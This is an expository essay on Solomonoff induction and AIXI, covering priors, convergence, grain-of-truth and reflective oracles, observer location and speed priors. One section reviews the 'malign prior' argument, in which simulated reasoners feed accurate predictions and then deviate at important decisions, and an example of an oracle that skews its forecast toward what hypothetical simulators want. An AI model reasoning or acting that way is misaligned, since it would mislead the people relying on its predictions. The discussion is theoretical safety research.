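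Heaven and hell are not recoverable. Asymptotic optimality only requires an agent to eventually make the best of its current situation, so an agent in hell is already optimal because every action there earns 0. To be sure of becoming optimal, an agent must also try every suspected trap in case it contains a reward. Leike credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the resulting dilemma that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

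The remedies are limited because departing from π really does lead to zero reward forever in some environments, and there the dogmatic prior's warning is correct. An agent that explores enough to overcome every false warning will also test the true ones. If it can't test a warning safely, it can use only its prior to judge whether the warning is true.

### The prior in recent work

Recent papers differ in how fully they account for AIXI's dependence on the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which is mainly about environments that contain other agents, states that a bad universal prior can stop AIXI from converging to optimal behaviour, and recommends added exploration such as Thompson sampling. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is careful to state AIXI's optimality relative to the universal prior. No other agent has a higher expected reward under that prior, but AIXI doesn't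 earn the most in every environment. The paper then presents the Legg-Hutter score, which also depends on the prior, as a formal measure of machine intelligence.

Other papers repeat claims that earlier results had undermined. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes AIXI as Pareto optimal and self-optimising. But every policy is Pareto optimal in the full class, and none is self-optimising there, as the heaven and hell example shows. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) says that AIXI eventually behaves optimally if the true environment has a positive prior probability, which contradicts Orseau's theorem. It does add that Self-AIXI, a variant that learns by predicting its own actions, needs adequate exploration.

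*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the best policy for any prior that gives positive weight to each environment in a countable class. By this definition, an agent with a dogmatic prior still counts as AIXI. The paper also proposes an agent that predicts its own future reward without modelling the environment. This agent still needs a prior, but over ways of predicting reward.

Troiani and Murfet state that M and the 2^−K mixture agree up to a constant factor, but only for sequence prediction. Such agreement guarantees much less for an agent. The ordinary mixture ξ and the dogmatic mixture ξ′ also agree up to a constant factor, yet AIXI may explore under ξ but keep following π under ξ′.

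## What if the true generator is not among the programs?

The bound K(μ) ln 2 on total error assumes that the true generator μ is one of the candidates in the mixture. The candidates form a countable list, but there are uncountably many infinite sequences, so most conceivable sources are missing from the list. Some sources follow no algorithm. Others are only partly computable, such as an arbitrary stream of pictures with correct labels, where only the labels follow a computable rule. A source may also contain agents as powerful as the predictor, which no program on the list can simulate.

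Hutter thinks we can safely ignore incomputable sources, because a physical system that no algorithm could simulate would overturn the widely accepted Church-Turing thesis. Sterkenburg finds this hard to evaluate and cites a statistician's remark that nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

### A guarantee for every sequence

Sterkenburg treats the candidates as rival forecasters instead of possible sources. If L_ν(x) is the total log loss of ν on the string x, then for every candidate ν and every string x,

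L_ξ(x) ≤ L_ν(x) − log₂ w(ν).

The proof takes three lines.

1. By dominance, ξ(x) ≥ w(ν)·ν(x).
2. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives −log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) − log₂ w(ν).
3. These logarithms are the total log losses, so this is the inequality above.

The true generator μ does not appear in the proof. Sterkenburg calls a predictor reliable if its forecasts converge to the true probabilities for every generator in some class. He calls it optimal if it does about as well as every predictor in some pool, whatever the data. He compares optimality to an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds whenever any method does.

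The difference matters on the sequence that Putnam's construction yields for the mixture, where ξ gives every bit a probability of 1/2 or less. The mixture loses at least 1 bit per symbol, so it is not reliable here. But the inequality implies that a predictor with a 1,000-bit description loses at least 999,000 bits on the first million symbols, compared with a million for tossing a coin. So no computable predictor does much better than guessing on this sequence.

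As with two versions of M, a limit on the difference in total loss doesn't guarantee that the mixture's forecasts converge, even if the rival's do. Suppose that, from the second symbol on, one predictor gives the correct t-th symbol a probability of 1 − 1/t. It loses 1 bit on symbol 2, 1 bit on symbols 3 and 4 together, 1 bit on symbols 5 to 8 together, and so on. A second predictor gives the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, … and 1 at all other steps. Their total losses never differ by more than 1 bit, but only the first predictor's forecasts converge. If the rival's total loss is finite, however, the mixture's is too, and the mixture's forecasts converge on the correct symbols.

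Sterkenburg's main doubt is about the pool, because optimality would be most convincing if the pool contained every usable method and the mixture were itself usable. Putnam's construction rules this out for computable predictors. Levin's wider class doesn't fully escape the problem, because M's forecasts are only limit-computable, which means that an algorithm's estimates converge to them but we never know how close the estimates are. Widening the pool to all limit-computable predictors doesn't help, because Putnam's construction also works at that level and, Sterkenburg argues, at every higher one. He concludes that there is no universal method of prediction. The inequality is still useful for comparing M with any particular computable predictor.

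### Sources close to a computable one

Hutter combines this comparison with the earlier argument about error. Let μ be any source, computable or not, and let ρ be any computable predictor. If D_n(μ‖ρ) is the relative entropy between them over n symbols, then

D_n(μ‖M) ≤ D_n(μ‖ρ) + K(ρ) ln 2, plus a constant.

The expected total squared Hellinger error of M is at most the left-hand side. The average error per symbol therefore tends to zero whenever some computable predictor's relative entropy grows more slowly than n. The earlier result on coins with an incomputable bias is a special case.

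Suppose a source prints zeros except for a single 1 in each block of 1,000 symbols, at a position no algorithm can compute. A computable predictor that always assigns a probability of 0.001 to a 1 loses about 11,400 bits over a million symbols. Ignoring constants, M's average error is therefore at most about 0.008, slightly less than the error of forecasting 60% heads for a fair coin. M may never predict where the 1s fall, but it still forecasts the zeros well. If the 1s became rarer and rarer at a computable rate, the average error would tend to zero.

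### Sequences in which only some bits follow a rule

Suppose that every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary, as in 00 11 11 00 11. The even bits soon become easy to predict. The usual bound applies if the odd bits are fair coin flips, because the whole sequence then has a simple generator, but it doesn't apply if the odd bits come from no computable source.

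The guarantee for every sequence limits only M's total loss, so it doesn't ensure good predictions of the repeated bits either. A predictor that gives each odd bit a probability of 1/2 and each repeated even bit a probability of 1 loses n/2 bits on n symbols, so M loses at most n/2 bits plus a constant. But if M loses 1,000 fewer bits than this predictor on the odd positions, the inequality allows it to lose 1,000 more on the even ones.

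In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) proved that M does learn such patterns if we normalise it by rescaling its forecasts to add up to 1. Their theorem covers any computable rule that, after each history, either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction. If the rule is never wrong on the sequence and predicts infinitely many bits, the probability that normalised M gives to those bits tends to 1.

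The proof compares M with m, the distribution in the coding theorem, which counts only programs that print exactly x and stop.

1. Take a program that prints the history x followed by the wrong bit. Run it, and stop it as soon as its output breaks the rule. This turns it into a program that prints exactly x and the wrong bit, then stops. Up to a constant factor, M therefore gives this string no more probability than m does.
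2. A short addition to a program can flip its last output bit, so m gives nearly the same probability to x followed by the right bit, again up to a constant factor.
3. Along every infinite sequence, the ratio m/M tends to zero. Programs that print the first n symbols and stop there have less and less weight compared with all the programs that print those symbols.

The weight of the wrong bit therefore becomes negligible compared with that of the right one.

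Step 3 relied on an unpublished proof that other mathematicians had sent privately. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version, and their 2026 paper supplies a proof. They show that if each value of m/M along a sequence is raised to a fixed power above 1, the sum is finite, so the ratio must tend to zero.

The rule only has to give an answer on every history that actually occurs. Lattimore and colleagues describe a sequence that lists programs, each followed by the first bit it prints. Some programs never print anything, but none of these are on the list, so normalised M learns to predict the output bits. They suspect that normalised M fails for rules that abstain by running forever. For example, the n-th bit of the halting sequence is 1 if the n-th program stops. Such a rule can predict every 1 by running the program and waiting for it to stop.

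### How fast M learns a selected pattern

Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the total error on the selected bits is at most the complexity of the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's result for classifiers shows that it can be larger. Even when bits repeat, the total can grow without limit, though very slowly. Raising each error to a power γ above 1 makes the sum finite, but for a rule with a k-bit program, their bound contains the factor 2^(γk), which is over a million for k = 20. A bound polynomial in k holds for classifiers with a time limit, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether one holds for all rules.

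They explain the infinite sum with a game between Alice, who represents the programs that break the rule, and Bob, who represents the probability of each history. Bob sends one unit of flow down the tree of binary strings, splitting it at each branch. Alice places a total weight of at most 1 on strings of her choice. Neither can take anything back, because approximations to M only rise. Alice wins if, along some path, the ratios of her weight on each string to Bob's flow through it add up to more than 1.

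Alice begins with a weight of 1/4 on each of the strings 0 and 00. Bob must send at least 1/2 through 0 to avoid losing at once. If he sends more, Alice places her remaining 1/2 on the string 1, which can no longer receive 1/2, and wins. If he sends exactly 1/2, all of it must also go through 00. Alice then places her remaining 1/2 on 01, which can never receive more than 1/2, and the ratios along that path total at least 1/4 + 1. By combining such traps on longer and longer strings, she can make the sum exceed any limit. Bob could keep the sum to at most 1 if he knew her moves in advance.

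In the sunrise problem, where each zero is a day on which the sun rises, M sees a long run of zeros and gives a probability close to 1 to the zeros continuing forever. Bauwens and Kuznetsov point out that this can fail if the zeros fill only the even positions and a black box supplies the odd bits. For some black boxes, the forecast that the next even bit is zero still tends to 1, but the product of all the future forecasts is zero. Someone who used these forecasts would become almost certain that the sun will rise tomorrow, yet be sure that one day it won't. As with the classifiers, no computable source has a positive chance of supplying such bits.

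The version of M that takes the inputs as given avoids the problem. For any sequence of inputs, its total error on the labels is at most K(f) ln 2 plus a constant, where f is the labelling rule. In practice, this version is the better choice whenever we know which bits we want to predict.

### What normalising changes

The 2011 theorem requires normalisation. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence of repeated bits on which the unnormalised forecast for the even bits does not converge to 1, because M keeps assigning substantial probability to the possibility that the sequence ends.

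The construction starts with a string z that M gives almost no probability of continuing. To find z for a chosen number n, we approximate M from below and, whenever the estimate for one continuation exceeds 2^−n, append the other bit. Each step gives up more than 2^−n of the available probability, so the process must stop at some finite string z. The two continuations of z have a total probability of at most 2^(1−n). But z has a probability of at least about 2^−K(n), because a program containing a description of n can print it. If n = 100 and K(n) is 12 bits, the probability M gives to any further symbol after z is at most 2^−87, up to a constant factor. Joining such strings and doubling every bit gives the sequence.

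Lattimore and colleagues found this surprising because other theorems about M's predictions don't depend on normalisation. The result supports Solomonoff's preference for normalising M. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think the failure occurs for some versions of M but not all. Sterkenburg objects that normalised M is only limit-computable, so we might as well average all limit-computable measures instead. Lattimore and colleagues point out that plain M's forecasts are also only limit-computable, so normalising makes prediction no harder.

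### The grain of truth problem

AIXI's class contains every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable. When two AIXI agents play a game, each agent's environment includes the other's decisions, which no program in its class produces. Each agent's mixture still predicts the other's moves almost as well as any computable model does, but its forecasts are not guaranteed to converge.

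In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who know the rules of a repeated game but not each other's strategies. Suppose each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use (a "grain of truth"), and each plays optimally given its beliefs. Play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses of players whose priors give positive probability to every strategy in the class.

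*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Say that each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Suppose every strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response, which is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon and then defect forever, is also in the class. If we add "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, some best responses fall outside the class.

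Simulating the opponent doesn't solve the problem, because a player who simulates an opponent who is simulating the player never finishes.

### Reflective oracles

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to settle for itself. Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A program gives a reflective oracle a machine T, an input x and a number p, and asks whether T prints 1 on x with probability greater than p. T may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and may answer at random if it is exactly p.

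This exception avoids a contradiction. Suppose T queries the oracle on whether T will print 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be false. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, T prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the exception allows a random answer in that case. Putnam's construction fails for the same reason; a program designed to do whatever the oracle rates less likely ends up behaving randomly. Sterkenburg's argument about higher levels of computability assumes oracles with fixed answers, so it doesn't rule out oracles that answer randomly.

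Leike and colleagues use the class of all environments that machines with a reflective oracle can produce. This class includes every computable environment and its own Bayesian mixture, for instance with weight 2^−K(T) on each machine T. To choose between two actions with values V₁ and V₂, an agent builds a machine that prints 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. Optimal agents are therefore in the class too. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which lets agents settle on the mixed strategies that many games require.

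Some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Leike and colleagues find one by searching through tables of rounded answers to the first k questions. They run each machine for k steps to check whether a table is consistent, then extend the table to more questions if it is and backtrack if it isn't.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, write that the 2016 paper did not state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers. The 2025 paper supplies a solution, with a proof that Bayesian players in a known repeated game approach an equilibrium.

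In an unknown game, a dogmatic prior can still keep players from reaching their best responses. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the matching player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other player always plays heads. The other player wins only a third of the rounds but could win them all by learning the pattern. If both players' priors lead them to expect zero reward for any change of strategy, however, neither changes. If they use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each player is within any fixed margin of its best response tends to 1. Leike adds that this doesn't guarantee cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting forever is also an equilibrium.

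The repair depends on the strong assumption that all players consult the same oracle. Many oracles satisfy the definition, and each fixes one consistent set of answers about how the players behave. Sharing an oracle therefore partly coordinates the players before the game begins.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) proposes agents that average over "universes", programs that output the agent's actions and percepts in a single sequence, whereas AIXI predicts only percepts. Under these hypotheses, the agent's own choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

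Complexity weights favour universes with similar agents. If a program for one agent takes 1,000 bits, a program for two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but a program for two copies of the same agent takes little more than 1,000. The paper proves that under a Solomonoff prior, the agent's policy and its environment always share some information.

This can change what the agent does. With the payoffs above, suppose an agent assigns probability q to its opponent making the same choice, whichever choice that is. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3q and defecting 5 − 4q, so the agent cooperates if q exceeds 5/7. If the opponent is an exact copy, q is 1. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's choice as evidence about what the copy will choose, which supports cooperating. Causal decision theory counts only what the action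 causes, and since the agent's choice doesn't affect the copy's, it recommends defecting. The paper defends the evidential view for agents that are part of the world they predict. But q comes from the prior, so even on that view, whether the agent cooperates with a merely similar opponent may depend on the universal machine.

These agents have a grain of truth problem too, because a universe that contains them lies outside the ordinary class. The paper solves it in two ways. The first extends reflective oracles to universes. The second uses a new oracle, the "reflective universal inductor", which answers questions about the forecasts of a single universal mixture over programs that can consult the same oracle. A reflective oracle may assign arbitrary outputs to machines that never stop, while the new oracle leaves out the probability of never stopping, as M does. However, the new oracle requires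 every agent to have the same prior and limits how many steps ahead agents can plan.

If these agents plan further and further ahead, and their priors also satisfy a condition called a grain of uncertainty, their play approaches a "subjective" equilibrium. Each agent then does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs, which may still be wrong about the results of actions it never takes.

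## What must a generating program contain to produce an observer's data?

A program that simulates our whole universe must also extract an observer's data from the simulation before it counts as a generating program for that data. A predictor attached to a camera, for example, receives only the camera's signal, and a program has weight in M only while its output matches that signal. A program that prints the full history of the universe soon fails to match and drops out of the sum. To stay in, it has to locate the camera inside the simulation and convert what happens there into the right string of bits.

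A program that produces an observer's data has to specify the laws and starting state of a world, the observer's location in it, and a rule for reading out the observations. The table gives the lengths in bits for two hypothetical worlds that both contain the data.

| | Laws and starting state | Location | Read-out rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 500 | 100 | 200 | 800 |
| World B | 50 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,250 |

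The prior favours A by a factor of 2^450 because the whole program for A is 450 bits shorter than the one for B. B's laws are shorter, and a ranking by laws alone would favour B by the same factor, but B is so large and varied that finding the observer in it takes 1,000 bits.

If the same data occur at many places in B, M adds the weights of all the programs that read them out. A billion such places, each with a 1,000-bit address, would offset about 30 of the 450 bits. Copies can't add weight indefinitely, because the addresses within one world form a prefix-free code and their weights sum to at most 1.

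### Hutter's subjective theory of everything

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, uses this accounting to judge theories in physics. A theory that describes everything is easy to find. A very short program can print the whole numbers in binary, one after another, as a single endless string (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). Every finite string occurs in it, including a complete record of our universe. Hutter calls this a theory of nothing, because nobody can predict anything from it without knowing where that record starts, and specifying the place takes about as many bits as the record itself.

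A program that runs all other programs, and so generates every computable universe, is less extreme. To use it, we have to specify which program generates our universe. The full description is only a constant number of bits longer than that program alone, so the larger theory is almost as good as ordinary physics but no better.

Hutter therefore scores pairs of programs. Program q generates a universe, and program s extracts one observer's data from it. Among the pairs that reproduce all the observations so far, he selects the one with the smallest

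Length(q) + Length(s).

If the theory is probabilistic, he adds the bits needed to encode the data, as in two-part MDL. The same lengths determine the weights in M.

Hutter also estimates how many bits it takes to specify an observer's location. If about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed and we list them by date of formation, the Sun's place in the list takes 75 bits. Picking the Earth out of eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one person out of seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111. Hutter guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest might take a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits, so the location adds less than 1%. On these figures, when scientists gave up theories with humanity at the centre for theories that put us at an arbitrary spot in a vast universe, specifying that spot added relatively few bits.

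The read-out rule can matter more. An Earth-centred model of the planets describes what astronomers see almost directly. A Sun-centred model has to convert positions relative to the Sun into positions in our sky. When both fit the data equally well, the Sun-centred model is better only if its simpler laws save more length than this conversion adds.

The 111 bits encode positions in lists of stars, planets and people, but a simulation of physics doesn't output such lists. Program s also has to locate stars, planets and people in the raw output, and convert a person's nerve signals or a camera's sensor readings into bits. Hutter counts the code for this as part of s but doesn't estimate its length, which could be far more than 111 bits.

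His proof of Occam's razor doesn't help with this either. He treats all long programs as equally likely, as in the earlier argument from impartiality, but to simplify the proof he considers only observers who see their entire universe, so locating the observer and reading out the data add nothing to the program's length.

McQueen and Müller debate Müller's Algorithmic Idealism, which holds that there is no fact about where in the world you are beyond your memories and experiences. The usual view is that there is such a fact, and that your memories and experiences leave it open. On Müller's theory, you are "an unembedded pattern" of data, and M gives the probability of each state you might be in next. McQueen defends the ordinary view that we live in an external world.

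Their test case is the Boltzmann brain, a copy of your brain that forms by chance in a very large universe. If such copies vastly outnumber ordinary brains, counting them suggests that you are probably one. The count is irrelevant on Müller's view. Hutter's accounting also makes it unlikely that you are one, without assuming idealism, because specifying where a chance copy is takes about as many bits as specifying its memories.

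### The argument that the prior is malign

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents inside some of the programs could manipulate predictions made with the universal prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument in more detail, with four premises.

1. **Reasoners arise in simple worlds.** Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. He allows up to 6 bytes for the rule and 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8 × 8 square, which is 112 bits in total.
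2. **They can control what a short program reads out.** The reasoners discover that their world is simple, and work out where a short program would be likely to read data from it. Xu allows 2 bytes for a rule such as "read this cell at these times".
3. **They predict our data.** They simulate other worlds and use those places to broadcast accurate predictions of what observers there will see. A program that simulates the reasoners and reads the broadcast then prints our data, so it keeps its weight.
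4. **They deviate when it matters.** When someone uses the prior for an important decision, the reasoners change the broadcast to promote their own aims.

M includes every program, so it certainly includes any such program. The Game of Life can carry out any computation, so if reasoning is a kind of computation, some starting pattern contains reasoners. It is a guess that a 64-bit pattern is enough, and Xu puts the likely total anywhere from 10 to 1,000 bytes. We can also only guess what the reasoners would want and do.

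Xu argues that a program can predict well and then deviate without the deviation being written into it. The program contains only the laws and starting state that produce the reasoners, and the reasoners choose the deviation. This is Xu's reply to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that only predicts well.

### How many bits the reasoners need to save

The direct program for our data simulates our world and reads out our observations. Suppose it takes 800 bits, like the one for world A. The reasoners' program has a short description of their own world, but it also has to pick out our data from everything they might broadcast.

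If they divided their broadcasts among all possible data in proportion to prior weight, picking out ours would take another 800 bits, and their program would always be longer. They can gain an advantage by skipping data that no important decision depends on. If the remaining data have a share 2^−S of the total prior weight, picking out ours takes only 800 − S bits.

| Part of the program | Direct | Through the reasoners |
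|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 500 | 112 |
| Location and read-out rule | 300 | 16 |
| 1% chance that the reasoners try this | 0 | 7 |
| Picking out our data from the broadcasts | 0 | 800 − S |
| Total | 800 | 935 − S |

With these numbers, the reasoners' program is shorter only if S is more than 135 bits. Xu estimates that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use a universal machine that suits the reasoners, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Together these save 30 to 40 bits, so the direct program still has at least 2^95 times the weight of the reasoners' program. However, most of the prior weight may belong to data that no observer sees, such as readings from inside a star. Skipping those data too could save many more bits. If S were 200, the reasoners' program would have 2^65 times the weight of the direct one. No one has calculated S, so the argument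 remains undecided.

Xu is more confident, based on a different comparison. He argues that the data before an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information, so the surviving programs must be at least a million bytes long, which leaves ample room for a world of reasoners that takes 1,000 bytes to specify. But a short program can print a megabyte, so the amount of raw data doesn't show that the surviving programs are long. If the data really are that complex, for example because of quantum randomness, the reasoners' program needs those bits too.

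### What a limit on total error allows

M's total expected error is finite if a computable generator produces the data. In a review under Xu's post, the researcher John Wentworth argues that enough data must therefore remove the reasoners' influence. He thinks the danger arises only where this guarantee fails, for instance where the world contains another Solomonoff predictor or reacts to the predictions. He expects that a theory that handles those cases would also deal with the reasoners.

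The guarantee limits how many errors occur, but not when. If the data are deterministic and the reasoners' programs start with 2^65 times the weight of the direct program, M can give the correct symbol a probability below one half at most 65 times. One of those errors could still occur at the only decision that matters.

According to a reply to Wentworth, the danger arises when some important decisions get no feedback and the reasoners inside a hypothesis can recognise those decisions. The reasoners can then predict accurately everywhere else, so the hypothesis loses no weight. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case in which feedback comes too late. People ask a predictor what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, and act on the answer at once. The true text corrects the predictor only a year after they have acted. The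 reply to Wentworth concedes that the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases, because it requires a predictor much weaker than the reasoners inside its own hypotheses.

### Can the reasoners control the output?

Michael Cohen (2021), in *Response to “What does the universal prior actually look like?”*, disputes the premise that reasoners inside a simulated world can control what the program reads out. He argues that their world exists on the machine's work tape, where nothing reveals what the machine prints on its output tape. Cohen calculates that even if the reasoners knew every other rule of a small machine, 80 unknown output instructions with three options each would leave 3^80 possibilities, and intelligence would not help them choose among these without evidence.

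Christiano answers in the comments that the reasoners don't need to identify the one true rule, because they can target many of the simplest rules at once by arranging star-sized clumps of matter, staging the highest-energy events in their universe, or building a quadrillion cameras. The direct program has to use a rule that reads a particular camera on Earth, and very few of the rules that print anything intelligible do that. He admits that an early camera in a less cluttered world may be easier to find, but considers this a small effect.

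Christiano has the stronger argument here, because not knowing the output rule only reduces the share of programs the reasoners control. If they control one rule in 1,000, their program needs about 10 more bits. But he believes this share is larger than the camera's based only on intuition about machines that nobody has examined.

Xu considers several objections to the later premises. Simulating other worlds might use resources that the reasoners would rather use in their own world, although a civilisation with enough computing power might not mind. Rival groups of reasoners might also push a decision in opposite directions and cancel out. Xu replies that a world only 10 bits simpler than its rivals has about 1,000 times their weight, so one group may dominate. He also suggests choosing the universal machine according to precise historical data. The reasoners would then have to reproduce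 that history to learn which machine we use, and this might cancel the 20 to 30 bits they save by targeting our machine. Another proposed remedy is to give programs less weight the longer they run, since a world may need a very long time to evolve reasoners.

### Is the fault in Solomonoff induction?

Vanessa Kosoy, another reviewer of Xu's post, thinks the problem would affect any powerful predictor that prefers simple hypotheses about its own inputs. In Kosoy's allegory, wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being finds simple laws for the world, but they don't explain why it is itself and not a milkmaid. The hypothesis that simulators chose its viewpoint does explain this, so the being sets out to serve the simulators.

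The simulators save bits on location and read-out by putting the being's viewpoint where a short program can find it. To remove this saving, Kosoy proposes infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which hypotheses describe the world without a rule linking it to one agent's inputs. A commenter under the review objects that the simulators would still gain from concentrating on important decisions. A predictor could refuse to answer when its hypotheses disagree, but the commenter estimates that this works only if the honest hypothesis is within about 30 bits of the malign ones, a factor of a billion in weight.

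David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) does without the universal prior. Instead of a simple world with a short program, it relies on a large world with many simulations. In its example, humanity asks a truthful oracle whether, in ten years, its president will approve of going to war with aliens or of giving in to their demands. The oracle reasons that simulators could easily create millions of copies of this moment, so it is probably in one of them. It works out what the simulators would want, concludes that they would reward giving in, and forecasts approval for that choice.

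Matolcsi disputes the step from a manipulated probability to a decision, rather than any premise. Suppose the chance of being in a simulation is 99.9%, but the decision matters a million times more if the world is real. The real case then has a weight of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, and the simulated case has a weight of 0.999, so someone who weighs the stakes should act as if the world were real. The mistake was to ask the oracle for a probability of approval when the decision depended on expected value. This answer works for people who care about total consequences, but Matolcsi admits he has no good answer for someone who cares only about their own experiences. He also thinks the problem probably doesn't matter in practice, at least in the intermediate term.

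### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, had previously thought that the argument refuted itself. If M gives a high probability to our being in a simulation, and M is the right way to reason, then we should believe it too, and nobody has manipulated us. (Müller's idealism would make this reply decisive, because on that view M's probabilities are the true chances.)

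Wyeth now accepts that M leaves out the fact that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it. M gives no special weight to data that reach a predictor, so the direct program needs extra bits to pick out a robot or a brain instead of a dust cloud. The reasoners' program avoids most of these bits because the reasoners care only about decision-makers. This advantage comes from a gap in M's assumptions, so it is not good evidence that we live in a simulation.

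The question then is whether the laws of the reasoners' world take more bits than a pointer to our planet and predictor. Wyeth quotes an estimate by the computer scientist Wei Dai for two worlds with the same laws but different starting states. The laws cancel, so the two programs differ only in the lengths of the starting state and the pointer, which Dai expects to be similar. Dai adds that a civilisation running a trillion simulations would then far outweigh the single real world. Wyeth replies in the comments that a trillion simulations don't get a trillion times the weight. Wyeth is right, because the addresses of all the copies must share a total weight of at most 1.

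Wyeth also lists obstacles to the premises. The reasoners' world must be simple yet produce intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a very late time may take many bits. Xu replies that some enormous numbers have short descriptions. The reasoners must also care about worlds they can never visit, and may have to coordinate with rivals whose behaviour they can't compute. Our world must be computable, and a predictor in it must be able to work out what the reasoners want.

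The threat should also fade over time if the reasoners intervene only at moments with short descriptions, because such moments become rarer and each one that passes without intervention is evidence against the hypothesis. Wyeth warns that this could take many years, and commenters disagree about whether the limit on total error is reassuring in the meantime. Wyeth guesses that the universal distribution "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate last edited in February 2026, lists nothing more recent.

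## What changes when running time counts as well as length?

M weights programs by length, regardless of how long they run. A 100-bit program that needs a trillion years to print its first symbol has the same weight as a 100-bit program that prints it at once. Calculating M(x) therefore means waiting for programs that may never print x, and there is no general method for identifying the ones that never will. A prior that gives slow programs less weight can avoid this endless wait, but using one requires an assumption about how quickly the source works.

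### Putnam's diagonal argument

By Putnam's argument, no computable predictor learns every computable sequence, so a cleverer way of calculating M would not help. Putnam made the argument in 1963 as an objection to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Sterkenburg (2018) recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam took Carnap to be looking for a universal learning machine, which should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern.

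At each step, Putnam's construction writes a symbol to which the predictor gives probability 1/2 or less. Laplace's rule, for example, gives a 1 the probability (number of ones + 1)/(n + 2) after n symbols. If we break ties in favour of 0, the construction produces 010101…, and the rule gives these symbols the probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, …, which never exceed 1/2 even though the sequence just alternates. Adding "alternate forever" to the predictor's candidates doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged predictor is also computable, so the construction yields another sequence that it fails to predict.

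Every computable predictor has a computable sequence on which it loses at least 1 bit per symbol, so its total loss there grows without limit. M's total loss on any computable sequence is finite, so M can't be computable. Anyone who wants forecasts has to use an approximation, which leads to the disagreements in Neth's dilemma.

### What semimeasures avoid

Sterkenburg explains Levin's way around the argument by comparing it with a standard fact about functions on whole numbers. Suppose a single program could compute every function that always returns an answer, so that, given i and x, it returned fᵢ(x). Then g(x) = fₓ(x) + 1 would also always return an answer, yet it would differ from every fᵢ at the input i, so no such program can exist. The contradiction disappears if the program also covers functions that sometimes run forever, because g is then fⱼ for some number j, and g(j) never returns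 an answer.

Semimeasures do the same for generators. Once we admit generators that may stop printing, the list can include its own mixture.

M's probabilities for whole strings can be approximated from below, but its forecasts, which are ratios of two such probabilities, cannot. If an algorithm could approximate the forecasts from below, it could search for a run of ones long enough that M gives a further 1 a probability above 1/2. Estimates from below never overshoot, so a single estimate above 1/2 would confirm that the run is long enough. The algorithm could then write a 0, search for another such run to add to the sequence, and keep repeating these steps. The resulting sequence would be computable and contain infinitely many zeros, each adding more than 1 bit to M's loss. But M's total loss on a computable sequence is finite, so no such algorithm exists.

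Since M's forecasts are incomputable anyway, Sterkenburg asks why we shouldn't simply average all computable measures. Solomonoff considered this mixture in 1964 and noted that it isn't computable. It learns every computable source, its probabilities for the next symbol sum to one, and its assumption about the source seems more natural than M's. M has the advantage that an algorithm can list its candidates, which is impossible for the computable measures alone.

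The conflict also arises when we give probabilities to scientific statements instead of to symbols. Putnam wanted a language rich enough to express science, and such a language must include arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines systems that give every truth of arithmetic probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. A weaker system based on what the axioms can prove does have definable probabilities, but they still aren't computable.

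### Two speed priors

Levin proposed a measure of complexity that includes running time. For a string x,

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p) + log₂(steps p takes to print x), over all programs p that print x.

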